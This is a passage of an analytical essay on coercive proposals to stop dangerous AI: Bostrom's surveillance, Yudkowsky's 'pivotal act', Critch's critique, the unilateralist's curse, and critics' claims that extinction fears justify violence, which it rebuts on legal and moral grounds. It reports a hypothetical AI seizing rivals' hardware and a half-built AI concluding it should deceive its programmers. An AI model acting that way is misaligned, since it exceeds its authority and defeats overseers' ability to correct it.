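Still, the paper describes the benefits of control at length and its dangers briefly, on the grounds that readers already know the dangers. A reader could easily get the impression that Bostrom had weighed them against each other.

He had been more direct about force in *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper imagines a laboratory inventing a form of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) that others could soon use to make self-copying machines able to destroy all life. Countries that refused to regulate it would first face diplomatic pressure. If that failed, he argued, a powerful state or coalition should be ready to attack them pre-emptively, because preventing human extinction overrides national sovereignty. He wanted no more force than necessary and suggested compensating the people of the country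 attacked. Yudkowsky's proposal for an airstrike two decades later rests on much the same reasoning.

The 2002 paper also shows that such judgments can look wrong later. It recommended developing surveillance technology vigorously, and it listed superintelligence alongside it because getting superintelligence early might reduce other dangers. A government that had forced the world to follow those recommendations would have sped up the technology that many advocates now most want to stop.

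### Objections to the surveillance

Bostrom concedes that the system could be abused to protect despots from rebellion or to help an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters, and that it could make everyone else dull and guarded. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would prove the ideology wrong. He admits that even building the system without using it creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch it on.

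He replies first that engineers might design the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it, and so that officials see only the information they need. His second reply is that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one that a frightened government would build after an attack. But he leaves open whether the safeguards would work, and the second reply assumes that careful people would keep control of the system. A world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow might be an existential catastrophe, so people who include future generations when they weigh the benefits of surveillance must also include them when they weigh the harms.

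Errors would be a problem even under honest rulers. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would face 800,000 false alarms. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Another objection is that the system would watch the wrong people. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* points out that the existential dangers so far, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, have come mainly from militaries and large companies, and predicts the same of AI. On that view, individuals pose a much smaller risk, and watching them all would not be worth it. This is convincing for AI as long as training the most advanced systems takes a large data center, because inspectors can visit data centers without making anyone wear a camera.

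The objection weakens if technology keeps giving ordinary people more destructive power. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) expects scientists to one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap procedures that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, and expects superintelligence to bring that day closer. He admits that this is largely an intuition, which he thinks comes more readily to physicists and chemists than to economists. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is growing more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

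Whether anyone needs the freedom tag therefore depends on a forecast about inventions that don't exist. Small groups of specialists make most such forecasts, and *Democratising Risk* urges them to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and let the public share in the judgment. This advice is easier to follow for AI, which is widely known, than for a danger that depends on a secret recipe.

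### The pivotal act

Unlike Bostrom's surveillance, which would require nearly every government to cooperate, a pivotal act would not require any government's cooperation. Yudkowsky explained the idea in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he posted in June 2022, nine months before his TIME article.

He argues that ever weaker groups are becoming able to build dangerous AI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He supposes that two years after the first developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be too. If the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the disaster, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

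Yudkowsky argues that a cautious company might build a weak AI that harms nobody, but this wouldn't stop a careless rival from building a strong one six months later. He concludes that one of the first developers to have powerful AI must carry out a pivotal act before the others catch up.

His example is to "burn all GPUs" with microscopic machines that would seek out the chips. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take, because the real candidates are all politically unacceptable. Since the real act is left unnamed, readers can't weigh its harm or check whether something milder would do.

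Yudkowsky argues that no much milder action would stop every other AI project. If a weak, safe AI could do it, people could probably do it already without AI. Any system strong enough to do it would also be strong enough to kill everyone, so its builders would first have to learn to control it. Most of *AGI Ruin* explains why he thinks they won't learn in time. His standard for success was very low, since he would have accepted a system that stopped the other projects with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

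The essay is therefore better evidence that he thought the situation was desperate than that he expected anyone to carry out the plan. The treaty he proposed in 2023 aims for a worldwide halt in hardware and software. The pivotal act rests on the assumption that such a halt is unavailable.

### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had already argued against the idea that April in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with safe AI should forcibly shut down the rest. Possible methods included hacking competitors, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running automated media campaigns against them and threatening them until they closed.

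Critch argues that merely planning unilateral action to end a reckless AI race makes such a race more likely. A company with such a plan must hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and they will cooperate badly with outsiders and, before long, with each other. Employees leave and talk, so rivals learn that the company means to break into their property, and they hurry to get powerful AI first. Once the company has its AI, the staff will feel pressed to use it before anyone can stop them.

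Critch accepts that AI is dangerous and that the world shouldn't let unsafe projects run, but he rejects the conclusion that a company should stop them on its own. Before a company has AI that could destroy its rivals' hardware, it will probably have other surprising systems, which it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help to regulate AI. He even supports developing tools to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, provided that the AI companies aren't the ones planning to build them.

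Critch's alternative, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is to reach the same result through many institutions. He gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Various states and companies would each design, build or install a part. He calls this a pivotal process. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, but he thinks it is safer because the world would change piece by piece, with no single group alarming the others.

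Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader wondered whether an American system would fire on a suspected AI in China or Russia, and how often it would be wrong. These are fair questions, and they raise the same problems of enforcement and bad intelligence that the treaty has.

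A more basic disagreement is whether governments will listen. One of Critch's readers thought supporters of pivotal acts had committed no fallacy and were just far more pessimistic about persuading institutions. The reader added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Yudkowsky challenged Critch to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, since that should be much easier.

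A pivotal act could also fail for political reasons. If a company disabled other people's computers, its government could arrest its staff and seize its AI. To prevent this, the company would need to be able to resist its government, which would make it more powerful than any institution that could correct its mistakes.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that 20 companies could each carry out a pivotal act that would be a disaster, and that all 20 want what is best for humanity. Each studies the question and has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the act would do good. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 64 percent.

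*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the general formula as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is each actor's chance of error and *N* is the number of actors. In this example, the chance would be 23 percent with five actors and 92 percent with 50. To bring the risk from 20 actors down to 5 percent, each would have to err only about once in 390 times.

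The problem resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions. If bidders make different guesses about what an oil field is worth, the highest guess wins and is probably too high. Similarly, the actor who goes ahead is usually the one who most overrates the result. Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, but one person was enough to start a plague that ruined large areas of farmland.

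The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but companies that use the same tests and read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of disaster would be 5 percent, so the true figure probably lies between that and the calculated one. The calculation also leaves out selfishness. A company that stood to gain from disabling its competitors might find the case for doing so more persuasive than it should.

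The same arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's premise, because if enough groups can build dangerous AI, one will probably misjudge the risk and build it, however careful the others are. But it counts equally against his conclusion, since one of these groups may also misjudge whether its own AI is safe enough to use for destroying the world's chips.

### Conformity and its limits

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias toward action. People can do this by sharing their evidence before deciding, or by lowering their estimate of the act's value as if everyone else had judged it harmful. They can also keep their opinion but let a law, an institution or a vote settle what they do, an approach the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought."

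Voting works very well in theory. If the 20 companies acted only when a majority approved, 11 would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion if their errors are independent. Collective restraint also has a precedent. In 1974 American microbiologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year.

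Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act will favor its supporters. In AI, such a vote would exclude every researcher who refused to build the technology, along with nearly everyone it might kill. The principle also does not restrain an actor who ignores the vote.

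Shared decisions have the opposite weakness. If every member must consent, the most pessimistic one can block a good plan, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Critch's pivotal process would have this weakness wherever it needed every major state to install its part.

Another objection is historical. The authors concede that many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others, and argues that people already face heavy pressure to conform, so a further rule would mostly slow progress. Several readers replied that modern technology can do worldwide and irreversible harm, so the historical record is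 a poor guide.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a sensible way to distinguish Ellsberg's leak from a pivotal act. Society often has safeguards against the curse already. For example, a chemist can put forward a doubtful drug because years of trials will catch its side effects. He thinks extra caution is necessary for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls under all three. It would be particularly unwise to undertake a pivotal act on one developer's judgment, since no later trial would catch the error. A company that burned the world's chips would end the debate by force, whereas Ellsberg gave the public information that it could check and debate.

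### Torres's charge

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies threats to humanity, objects to longtermism, the way of thinking behind all these proposals. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else. Torres told Farsight, a magazine about the future, that longtermism "could be used by true believers to justify extreme measures, including violence".

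The worry comes from counting future lives in expected value. If a trillion future lives are at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation. By that calculation alone, an atrocity that killed 900,000 people would be worth committing if it lowered the risk by that much, and someone who sincerely believed the numbers could excuse almost anything.

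Defenders reply that Torres quotes selectively. In one much-discussed case, Torres cited Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk, but left out Bostrom's opening words, "For standard utilitarians." Utilitarians judge acts only by their effect on total well-being, and Bostrom was working out what their theory implies. In *Existential Risks*, he likewise called maximizing the chance of avoiding existential disaster "at best" a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims too. Many longtermists also hold that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and most advocates have rules against acting on a private calculation of this kind.

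Bostrom doesn't recommend atrocities, and these replies answer the accusation that he does. They are less effective against what Torres told Farsight, because a true believer, like a critic, can ignore the qualifications. People have excused atrocities in the name of nations, religions and revolutions, so the possibility of misuse doesn't set longtermism apart. Torres would need evidence that longtermists are more willing than other people to accept such acts.

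## The argument that belief in extinction would justify private violence

Torres worried that a true believer in longtermism might excuse violence. Some critics make the stronger claim that anyone who really expects AI to kill everyone ought to approve of attacking the people who build it. Critics use this argument to make the belief look dangerous, or to suggest that the people who profess it don't mean it, and hardly anyone uses it to recommend violence.

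### The premises

Critics rarely set out the whole argument, which needs five premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction.
2. Identifiable people are bringing this about.
3. Lawful attempts to stop them are failing.
4. Violence against them would make extinction less likely.
5. People may do grave harm to prevent far graver harm.
6. Therefore, private violence against these people is permissible.

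Premise 1 alone does not commit anyone to violence. If it did, the several people who run AI companies and accept some version of it would have to approve of attacks on their own companies. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly," according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

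Some activists state premise 2 as a criminal accusation. City Journal reported that one of Stop AI's founders has said OpenAI's executives should be "charged with attempted murder of eight billion people." Taken literally, this is a demand for a trial, which is lawful force. But it also portrays the executives as killers caught in the act, and most people think bystanders may use force against such killers.

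If people apply premise 5 by expected value alone, it has no built-in limit, because even a tiny reduction in the risk could excuse a killing. Nobody can measure changes that small, or be sure that an attack wouldn't raise the risk. Philosophers use the term "naive consequentialism" for acting on such a guess while ignoring rules, side effects and one's own likely errors.

### Who makes the argument

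Many recent versions of this argument appeared in the days after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Jordan Schachtel, in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, asked what moral framework would allow people who expect extinction to stop at writing op-eds. He concluded that they had built an ideology "with no logical ceiling on justified action." The technology investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called violence the ideology's "predictable endpoint" and compared its reasoning to a trolley problem with one life on one track and all of humanity on the other. Another essay from that week was titled *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*.

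A few accelerationists went further and taunted advocates for not attacking anyone. Yudkowsky reproduces some of their posts in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, including some from before the attack, but notes that other accelerationists objected to them.

People also use the argument in reverse, to argue that nobody really believes in the danger. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, some readers decided he couldn't be sincere. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* sums up their reasoning as "if you really believed this you'd be bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter."

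People closer to the movement have occasionally raised the question. In 2023 someone asked on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo?* The questioner thought violence seemed to be "the logical conclusion of their worldview," and counted coordinated cyberattacks as violence. In the discussion, they added that an attack would only have to slow the labs down while governments negotiated.

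One person who replied had "only ever heard people say that someone else's views imply this argument." Someone may since have made it sincerely. Prosecutors say the man charged with the Altman attack had written in favor of killing, according to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026).

### "It would not work"

The critics are most persuasive when they examine advocates' reasons for rejecting the conclusion. Anyone who accepts the first three premises needs a principled reason to reject it, and advocates often answer that violence would not work. An X account called Accelerate Harder objected that believing violence is ineffective is different from not wanting it. According to The AI Daily Brief, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the advocates' condemnations of violence reminded him of the disclaimer "this is not financial advice."

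Tan cites an exchange in which a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking data centers himself. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the journalist would conclude that AI had been stopped after seeing a headline that he had done so. Tan concludes that "his restraint is strategic, not moral."

Suppose that killing one person really would end all dangerous AI development. Someone who objected to violence only because it fails would then have no reason to object.

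Tan is wrong, though, to infer that Yudkowsky is such a person. People who give one reason for not doing something often have others. According to a reader's comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, when people asked Yudkowsky whether he meant that terrorism would be worth it if it worked, he denied having said so and linked to an essay titled *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In *Only Law* itself, he explains that he emphasizes the practical argument against violence because it should be enough for everyone, whereas a moral appeal would leave some people unconvinced. That is a sensible way to talk to someone who is considering an attack, but it is less reassuring to everyone else. The same reader observed that long arguments about why terrorism fails make some people uneasy when they expected to hear that it is evil.

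The critics also underrate how much it matters morally whether violence works. Hurting someone may be permissible if it saves a life, but is just cruelty if it brings no benefit. Most accounts of when people may use force to protect others therefore require that the force have some chance of succeeding.

### The comparison with defending other people

Nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks it is sometimes permissible to kill an attacker to save his victim. Someone who believed the first four premises might claim to be doing the same on behalf of humanity. But law and ordinary morality limit this permission. The threat usually has to be imminent, the force must be necessary and proportionate, and the target must have lost the usual protection against harm.

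In California murder and attempted murder cases, Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 505. Justifiable Homicide* (2025) tells jurors that, for the act to be justified, the defendant must reasonably have believed that someone was in imminent danger of death or great bodily injury. A related instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3470. Right to Self-Defense or Defense of Another (Non-Homicide)*, addresses the expected-value argument almost directly: "Belief in future harm is not sufficient, no matter how great or how likely." A defendant who persuaded the jury that extinction was nearly certain within ten years could therefore still have no defense.

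A sincere belief wouldn't help the killer much either. California can reduce a murder to voluntary manslaughter when the killer's belief was honest but unreasonable, though the Judicial Council of California requires that he actually believed the danger was imminent. Federal law poses a further obstacle because the Ninth Circuit's *5.10 Self-Defense* allows force only against "the immediate use of unlawful force," and training a large AI model is legal.

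The danger isn't imminent in the ordinary sense either. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, though some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

Philosophers are often less strict than courts about how imminent a threat must be to justify self-defense. Suppose a kidnapper has promised to kill his hostage on Friday, and her only chance to overpower him comes on Tuesday. Few people would tell her to wait. Someone who shares MIRI's view that the first serious failure could kill everyone might say that humanity is in the same position. The cases differ because the hostage knows what her kidnapper intends and will be free if she overpowers him, while attacking an AI executive offers humanity no comparable escape.

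The argument fails most seriously on necessity. Defenders must compare their options and choose the least harmful one that is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a victim who can either kill his attacker, with a 90 percent chance of saving himself, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10 percent chance. Killing seems necessary here, but it might not be if breaking the arm had a 70 percent chance of saving him.

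For AI, the gentler option is to campaign for a law or treaty. A campaign with even a 5 percent chance of success is better than an attack with almost none, and an attack might also ruin the campaign. Premise 3 doesn't solve this problem. Schachtel asks what advocates will do if democracy proves too slow, but violence would not become effective even if lawful means failed completely.

Some philosophers think force can be justified even when it cannot succeed. In their standard case, gunmen surround a man named Wayne and are about to kill him, and he has enough bullets to shoot only one or two of them. It seems harsh to say that he must die without firing, and some justify his shots as a defense of his honor or a protest against the wrong. But Wayne is shooting at people who are trying to kill him at that moment, so the example does little to justify violence by someone who travels to an executive's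 home to make a point.

Proportionality is the condition the argument meets most easily. A woman may not use a flamethrower on someone who is about to slap her, but almost any harm to a guilty attacker would be proportionate if it really saved eight billion people. Harm to bystanders is much harder to justify, because the good achieved must be far greater than the harm. Saving humanity would meet that standard too, but a small chance of slightly delaying a company is a much weaker justification for endangering an executive's family and neighbors.

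The remaining condition concerns the target. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes killing an innocent person to avert a disaster from killing someone who is "liable" to be killed, meaning that his own conduct has made it the case that killing him would not wrong him. An innocent person keeps his rights even when averting a disaster justifies harming him, so he is owed compensation, and some philosophers think he may fight back.

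Whether AI executives could be liable depends on how one judges the case of a careful driver. She maintains her car well but loses control of it through no fault of her own, and it will kill a pedestrian unless he blows it up with her inside. On one view she isn't liable, because she did nothing blameworthy. McMahan thinks she is, because she knowingly chose a risky activity and her drive happened to threaten an innocent person. An executive who publicly estimates a 25 percent chance of disaster and continues anyway has accepted far more risk than the driver did, so McMahan's view gives some support to premise 2.

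The self-defense argument does not support an attack now. A pedestrian may blow up a car that is about to hit him, but he may not blow up parked cars because one of their owners might skid someday. Similarly, nobody yet knows which AI company, if any, will build the system that goes wrong.

Large projects also raise the question of whether small contributions count. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a liter of water, and 100 liters are enough to drown her. Many people think she may kill one helper if that is the only way to escape, even though his liter makes no difference. If small contributions to AI count in the same way, the possible targets include chip designers, shareholders and customers who pay for a chatbot. Few people could accept that result, but if small contributions don't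 count, most of the people behind AI are not liable at all.

### Why the argument cannot show that AI is safe

Even if believing that AI will cause human extinction did justify violence, that would not show the belief is false. Rejecting a factual claim because believing it would have bad results is a fallacy known as the appeal to consequences. Yudkowsky mocks this reasoning by imagining laws of physics that prevent any event someone could use to argue for violence. Whether engineers can control a superintelligence depends on how such systems work.

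The mistake is easier to see in older disputes. A few opponents of abortion have murdered doctors, and nearly all the others condemn the murders. Neither fact settles whether abortion is wrong. One LessWrong user made the same comparison with ethical vegans, who think farms inflict terrible suffering on animals but mostly don't attack farmers. Yudkowsky points out that people who feared in 1945 that the spread of nuclear weapons would end in war didn't attack the owners of uranium mines, because that wouldn't have stopped the spread.

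Tan comes close to the fallacy. After describing the violence he blames on the belief, he writes that AI developers "are not committing mass murder" and are building tools that transform medicine and science. He may be right, but he gives no evidence about the risk. Schachtel is more careful, since he mainly asks believers to explain their limits and doesn't try to prove that AI is harmless.

The charge that advocates are insincere fails because their peaceful behavior would show disbelief only if believing in the danger gave them good reason to be violent. The comparison with defending others suggests that it doesn't. Goedecke adds that people in the field have spelled out the same fears for about two decades, since long before there was any money in it. He says some of them build AI because they think somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and that humanity's best hope is for a careful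 group to do it first.

Critics who use both versions of the argument can fault advocates whether or not they are violent. They take peaceful behavior as proof that advocates are lying about their belief, but blame the belief if even one advocate commits violence.

Still, it is fair to ask anyone who says that everyone may soon die what they would refuse to do even if every campaign failed. One reader of *Only Law* asked Yudkowsky much the same question as Schachtel: "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?" An honest advocate of nonviolence would answer that people should keep trying lawful means even if they expect to lose.

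Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* points out that AI executives have given the same warnings, so they should face the same question. Accelerationists who believe that delaying AI will cause millions of deaths by postponing cures should also explain what limits they accept, because someone could use that belief to excuse violence against regulators.

### The debate over the TIME article

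Critics often cite the TIME article as proof that the movement has already accepted violence. Liron Shapira hosts the online show Doom Debates and puts the chance of doom by 2050 at about 50 percent. A few days after the attack on Altman's home, he invited anyone to argue that people like him had called for violence. John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked at companies such as Microsoft and Google, took up the invitation.

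Shapira published their full discussion in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, and it was friendlier than most. Alioto agreed at once that Yudkowsky had never called for lawless violence and bore no responsibility for other people's crimes. But he objected to the word "airstrike" appearing in a popular magazine when no treaty existed. He called this violent rhetoric and thought it could only hurt Yudkowsky's cause. He advised advocates to imitate the astronomer Carl Sagan, who argued publicly against nuclear weapons, and not the Weather Underground, a radical group that bombed the US Capitol.

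Shapira compared the proposal to a tree of possibilities. On most branches, countries sign and obey the treaty, and on only one branch somebody defies every warning and loses a data center. He thought it was misleading to describe the whole proposal by that branch, since any law with serious enforcement has a similar one.

He then asked how Alioto would have worded the sentence. Alioto said he would have agreed with a call for "sufficient enforcement," and accepted that the phrase could cover military action. Shapira concluded that the two versions differed mainly in how openly they mentioned the bombs. Vaguer wording might have alarmed fewer people, but Shapira feared it would also let governments settle for a fine, such as a billion dollars a year, that a country hoping to get rich from superintelligence would happily pay.

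Alioto made a stronger argument with the familiar objection about countries outside the treaty. He imagined the coalition bombing a data center in Paris that was only streaming video games. Shapira partly conceded, saying it would be fair to call it lawless if the United States and China bombed countries that had refused to join. This objection would apply equally to a politely worded treaty.

The two men never agreed on what "violent rhetoric" means. Alioto applied the term to any proposal that mentions violence, and accepted that this included a policy of shooting intruders at a dangerous site, which he considered justified. The TIME article clearly fits that definition, but so do many ordinary laws, and fitting it doesn't show whether the article's author would excuse a firebombing.

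Near the end, Shapira asked whether a high estimate of the danger implies that people should call for violence, or at least condone it, as the writer Sarah Haider had suggested. Alioto, apparently thinking the question was about airstrikes, called this "an absolutely valid argument." When Shapira explained that he meant attacks like the one on Altman's home, Alioto answered, "I categorically reject it."

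## Why most advocates reject private violence

Most prominent advocates reject attacks on AI developers as firmly as Alioto does, but their reasons differ. Some say violence would not stop AI, some say it would be wrong even if it did, and some say nobody can tell whether an attack would make extinction more or less likely. Many hold all three views, but it matters which one a person relies on, because they don't all apply to the same cases.

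In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the vast majority of leading figures worried about extinction have consistently condemned illegal violence for years. He thinks a few people have come close to the line, and he tells them to stop.

### Replaceable people and companies

Yudkowsky makes the practical case against private violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published within days of the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. He starts from the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Driving an AI company out of a city would therefore not protect the city's residents, and if Iceland were the only country that still allowed large data centers, the danger could come from Iceland.

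He then argues that no single person matters much to the outcome. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut the lab down, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would take jobs at other companies. Researchers are all working on the same problems, so if one of them died, someone else would make the same discovery a few months later.

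Yudkowsky says much the same about companies. AI developers want more chips than Nvidia can make, so if a government ruined one developer, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used.

OpenAI's history suggests that removing an AI company's leader may not stop its work. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, and within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board gave in and he returned. Had it refused, most of the work would probably have continued at Microsoft.

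In many other campaigns, a small victory does a small amount of good. Blocking one coal-fired power plant, for example, keeps that plant's carbon dioxide out of the air. Yudkowsky argues that AI is different, because shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the lives at stake. Everyone would still die, only slightly later. He adds that the delay would be less than 5 percent, since research doesn't speed up or slow down in proportion to the number of people doing it.

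A hypothetical example shows how small the delay could be. Suppose a company that does 20 percent of the world's AI research goes bankrupt, and its rivals take over nine tenths of its work. The world would lose 2 percent of its AI research. If superintelligence was five years away and progress slowed by the full 2 percent, it would arrive about five weeks late.

One reader of the essay objected that delay can be valuable. If Google closed its AI lab while in the lead, governments might gain months to pass laws, and other companies or countries might follow its example. Another reader replied that some local efforts help build a coalition for worldwide action, while political violence makes this harder. Yudkowsky is too dismissive of local campaigns, but a small lawful victory is valuable mainly because others may want to copy it, and few governments want to follow the example of a violent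 attack.

The replaceability argument is awkward for advocates because AI researchers also use it to excuse their own work, saying that if they quit, someone else would take the job. Yudkowsky concedes that this is true, "whether or not you consider it an excuse." Resigning therefore does little to slow AI directly, and its value lies in what the public learns from it.

The argument also depends on the current state of the AI industry, in which several rich companies compete for the same staff and chips. Someone who rejected violence for this reason alone would have to check from time to time that it still applied, and most people would want others to have a better reason for rejecting violence.

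### Rights and their limits

After the attack, PauseAI objected to violence on moral grounds, calling violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for," according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Mowshowitz wrote that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective."

The most familiar defense of this position is that people have rights, which limit what others may do to them even for a good result. Philosophers call such theories deontological. In a standard example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. An executive asleep at home has the same right to life as the visitor, unless his own conduct has made him liable to defensive force. Even then, the force would have to be necessary.

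Rights theorists disagree about whether people may violate rights when the stakes are enormous. Robert Nozick, who gave one of the strictest modern defenses of rights in 1974, left open whether people might violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror." Philosophers who allow such an exception would surely count human extinction as a catastrophe, but it covers only acts that would prevent the catastrophe. Someone who can't show that an attack would avert extinction doesn't qualify for the exception.

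On this view, the moral objection to violence depends partly on the practical one. People who allow no exceptions avoid that problem, but they have to say that killing one innocent person would be wrong even to save eight billion, which many find hard to believe.

### Corrupted judgment

Yudkowsky had defended a strict rule on other grounds in 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he argues that people can't trust their own judgment when it tells them to seize power or do harm for the common good. He thinks humans evolved to rebel against corrupt leaders in the sincere belief that they would do better, and to enjoy the same privileges once in charge. Feeling righteous is therefore poor evidence that an act is right. He calls this "running on corrupted hardware." His remedy is the seemingly contradictory rule that people who care about their tribe should refuse to murder even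 when a murder would benefit it.

Invented numbers help explain the rule against killing for the greater good. Suppose 10,000 people consider such a killing, and it would be for the best in only one case. If 1 percent of the others wrongly believe it would be for the best in theirs, about 100 people are sure and mistaken, and at most one is sure and correct. Anyone who feels sure should therefore conclude that he is probably one of the 100. Feeling more certain doesn't help, because the mistaken people feel that way too.

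Philosophers ask whether you would push one innocent person in front of a train to save five. Yudkowsky suggests replying that a human being can never be as certain of the facts as the question requires. He admits this looks like a dodge, and says he wouldn't object if a well-designed AI pushed the person, since it would lack the human tendency to be corrupted by power. He calls the ban on humans doing so "just consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up." Humans who let the end justify the means tend to cause disasters, so humans shouldn't reason that way.

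Garry Tan called Yudkowsky's restraint strategic and not moral. He is partly right, because Yudkowsky doesn't think prohibitions on violence are basic moral truths. But someone whose restraint was only strategic would abandon it if they calculated that violence would help, whereas Yudkowsky's rule is to distrust that calculation.

Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions*, written the same month, adds that some acts are like bets that usually win but occasionally ruin the gambler for reasons he never considered. It then considers the objection that a clever person could include all these warnings in the calculation and do the harmful thing if the expected benefit were still greater than the harm.

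Yudkowsky thinks a person who has reasoned his way to murder is in a similar position to a half-finished AI that has concluded it ought to deceive its programmers. The programmers should want the AI to shut down automatically, because that conclusion is a sign that something has gone wrong. If the AI could first reconsider whether to shut down, the same fault would probably lead it to carry on. He also says that people who believe they have outgrown their ethics always want looser rules. Someone made the same point in the LessWrong discussion *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo?*, writing that "people who think their case is an exception are nearly always wrong."

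Yudkowsky then describes a case he can't bring himself to condemn. In 1944 Knut Haukelid and other Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water, which Germany wanted for its nuclear program. A watchman found them, believed their story that they were hiding from the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid shook his hand but didn't warn him, and 18 people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, yet he writes that he "can't say a word against it." He ends the essay unsure whether any such rule should hold in every possible situation.

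The ferry sabotage is a weak precedent for private violence. The saboteurs were fighting in a declared war and had asked London whether the operation was worth the reprisals it might bring. Their commanders said it was, so the decision didn't rest on one man's private theory about the future. But the case shows that Yudkowsky's rule is a very strong presumption, not an absolute ban.

His warning about corrupted judgment also applies to the people who run AI companies, since they are seeking enormous power and believe they will use it well. Altman seems to recognize the problem. After the attack on his home, he wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that the prospect of controlling very advanced AI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things."

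### A rule for everyone

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among rationalists, explains in *What Deontological Bars?* why a person who cares about results might still keep absolute rules. He uses the term "constraint consequentialists" for people who try to improve the world, but only by means that certain fixed rules allow. One rule forbids assassinating elected leaders, even very bad ones whose policies will kill thousands. Whoever the leader is, some gun owner will think his policies are that bad, so without the rule every leader would face constant attempts on his life, and the country would collapse or become a security state.

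One argument against private violence is that everyone could claim the same permission. An advocate who claimed a right to attack people over a forecast would have no good reply to an accelerationist who claimed the same right over the opposite forecast. This argument does not depend on any theory about evolution or corrupted hardware. Mowshowitz says some accelerationists have already threatened their opponents, on the theory that AI will cure diseases and that anyone who delays it is a murderer. He quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who said in April 2026 that an investor had called for violence against him.

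### Naive consequentialism and FTX

Effective altruists learned a painful lesson about such reasoning from a case that involved no violence. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give away most of his fortune and was one of the movement's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022 after lending billions of dollars of its customers' money to his trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

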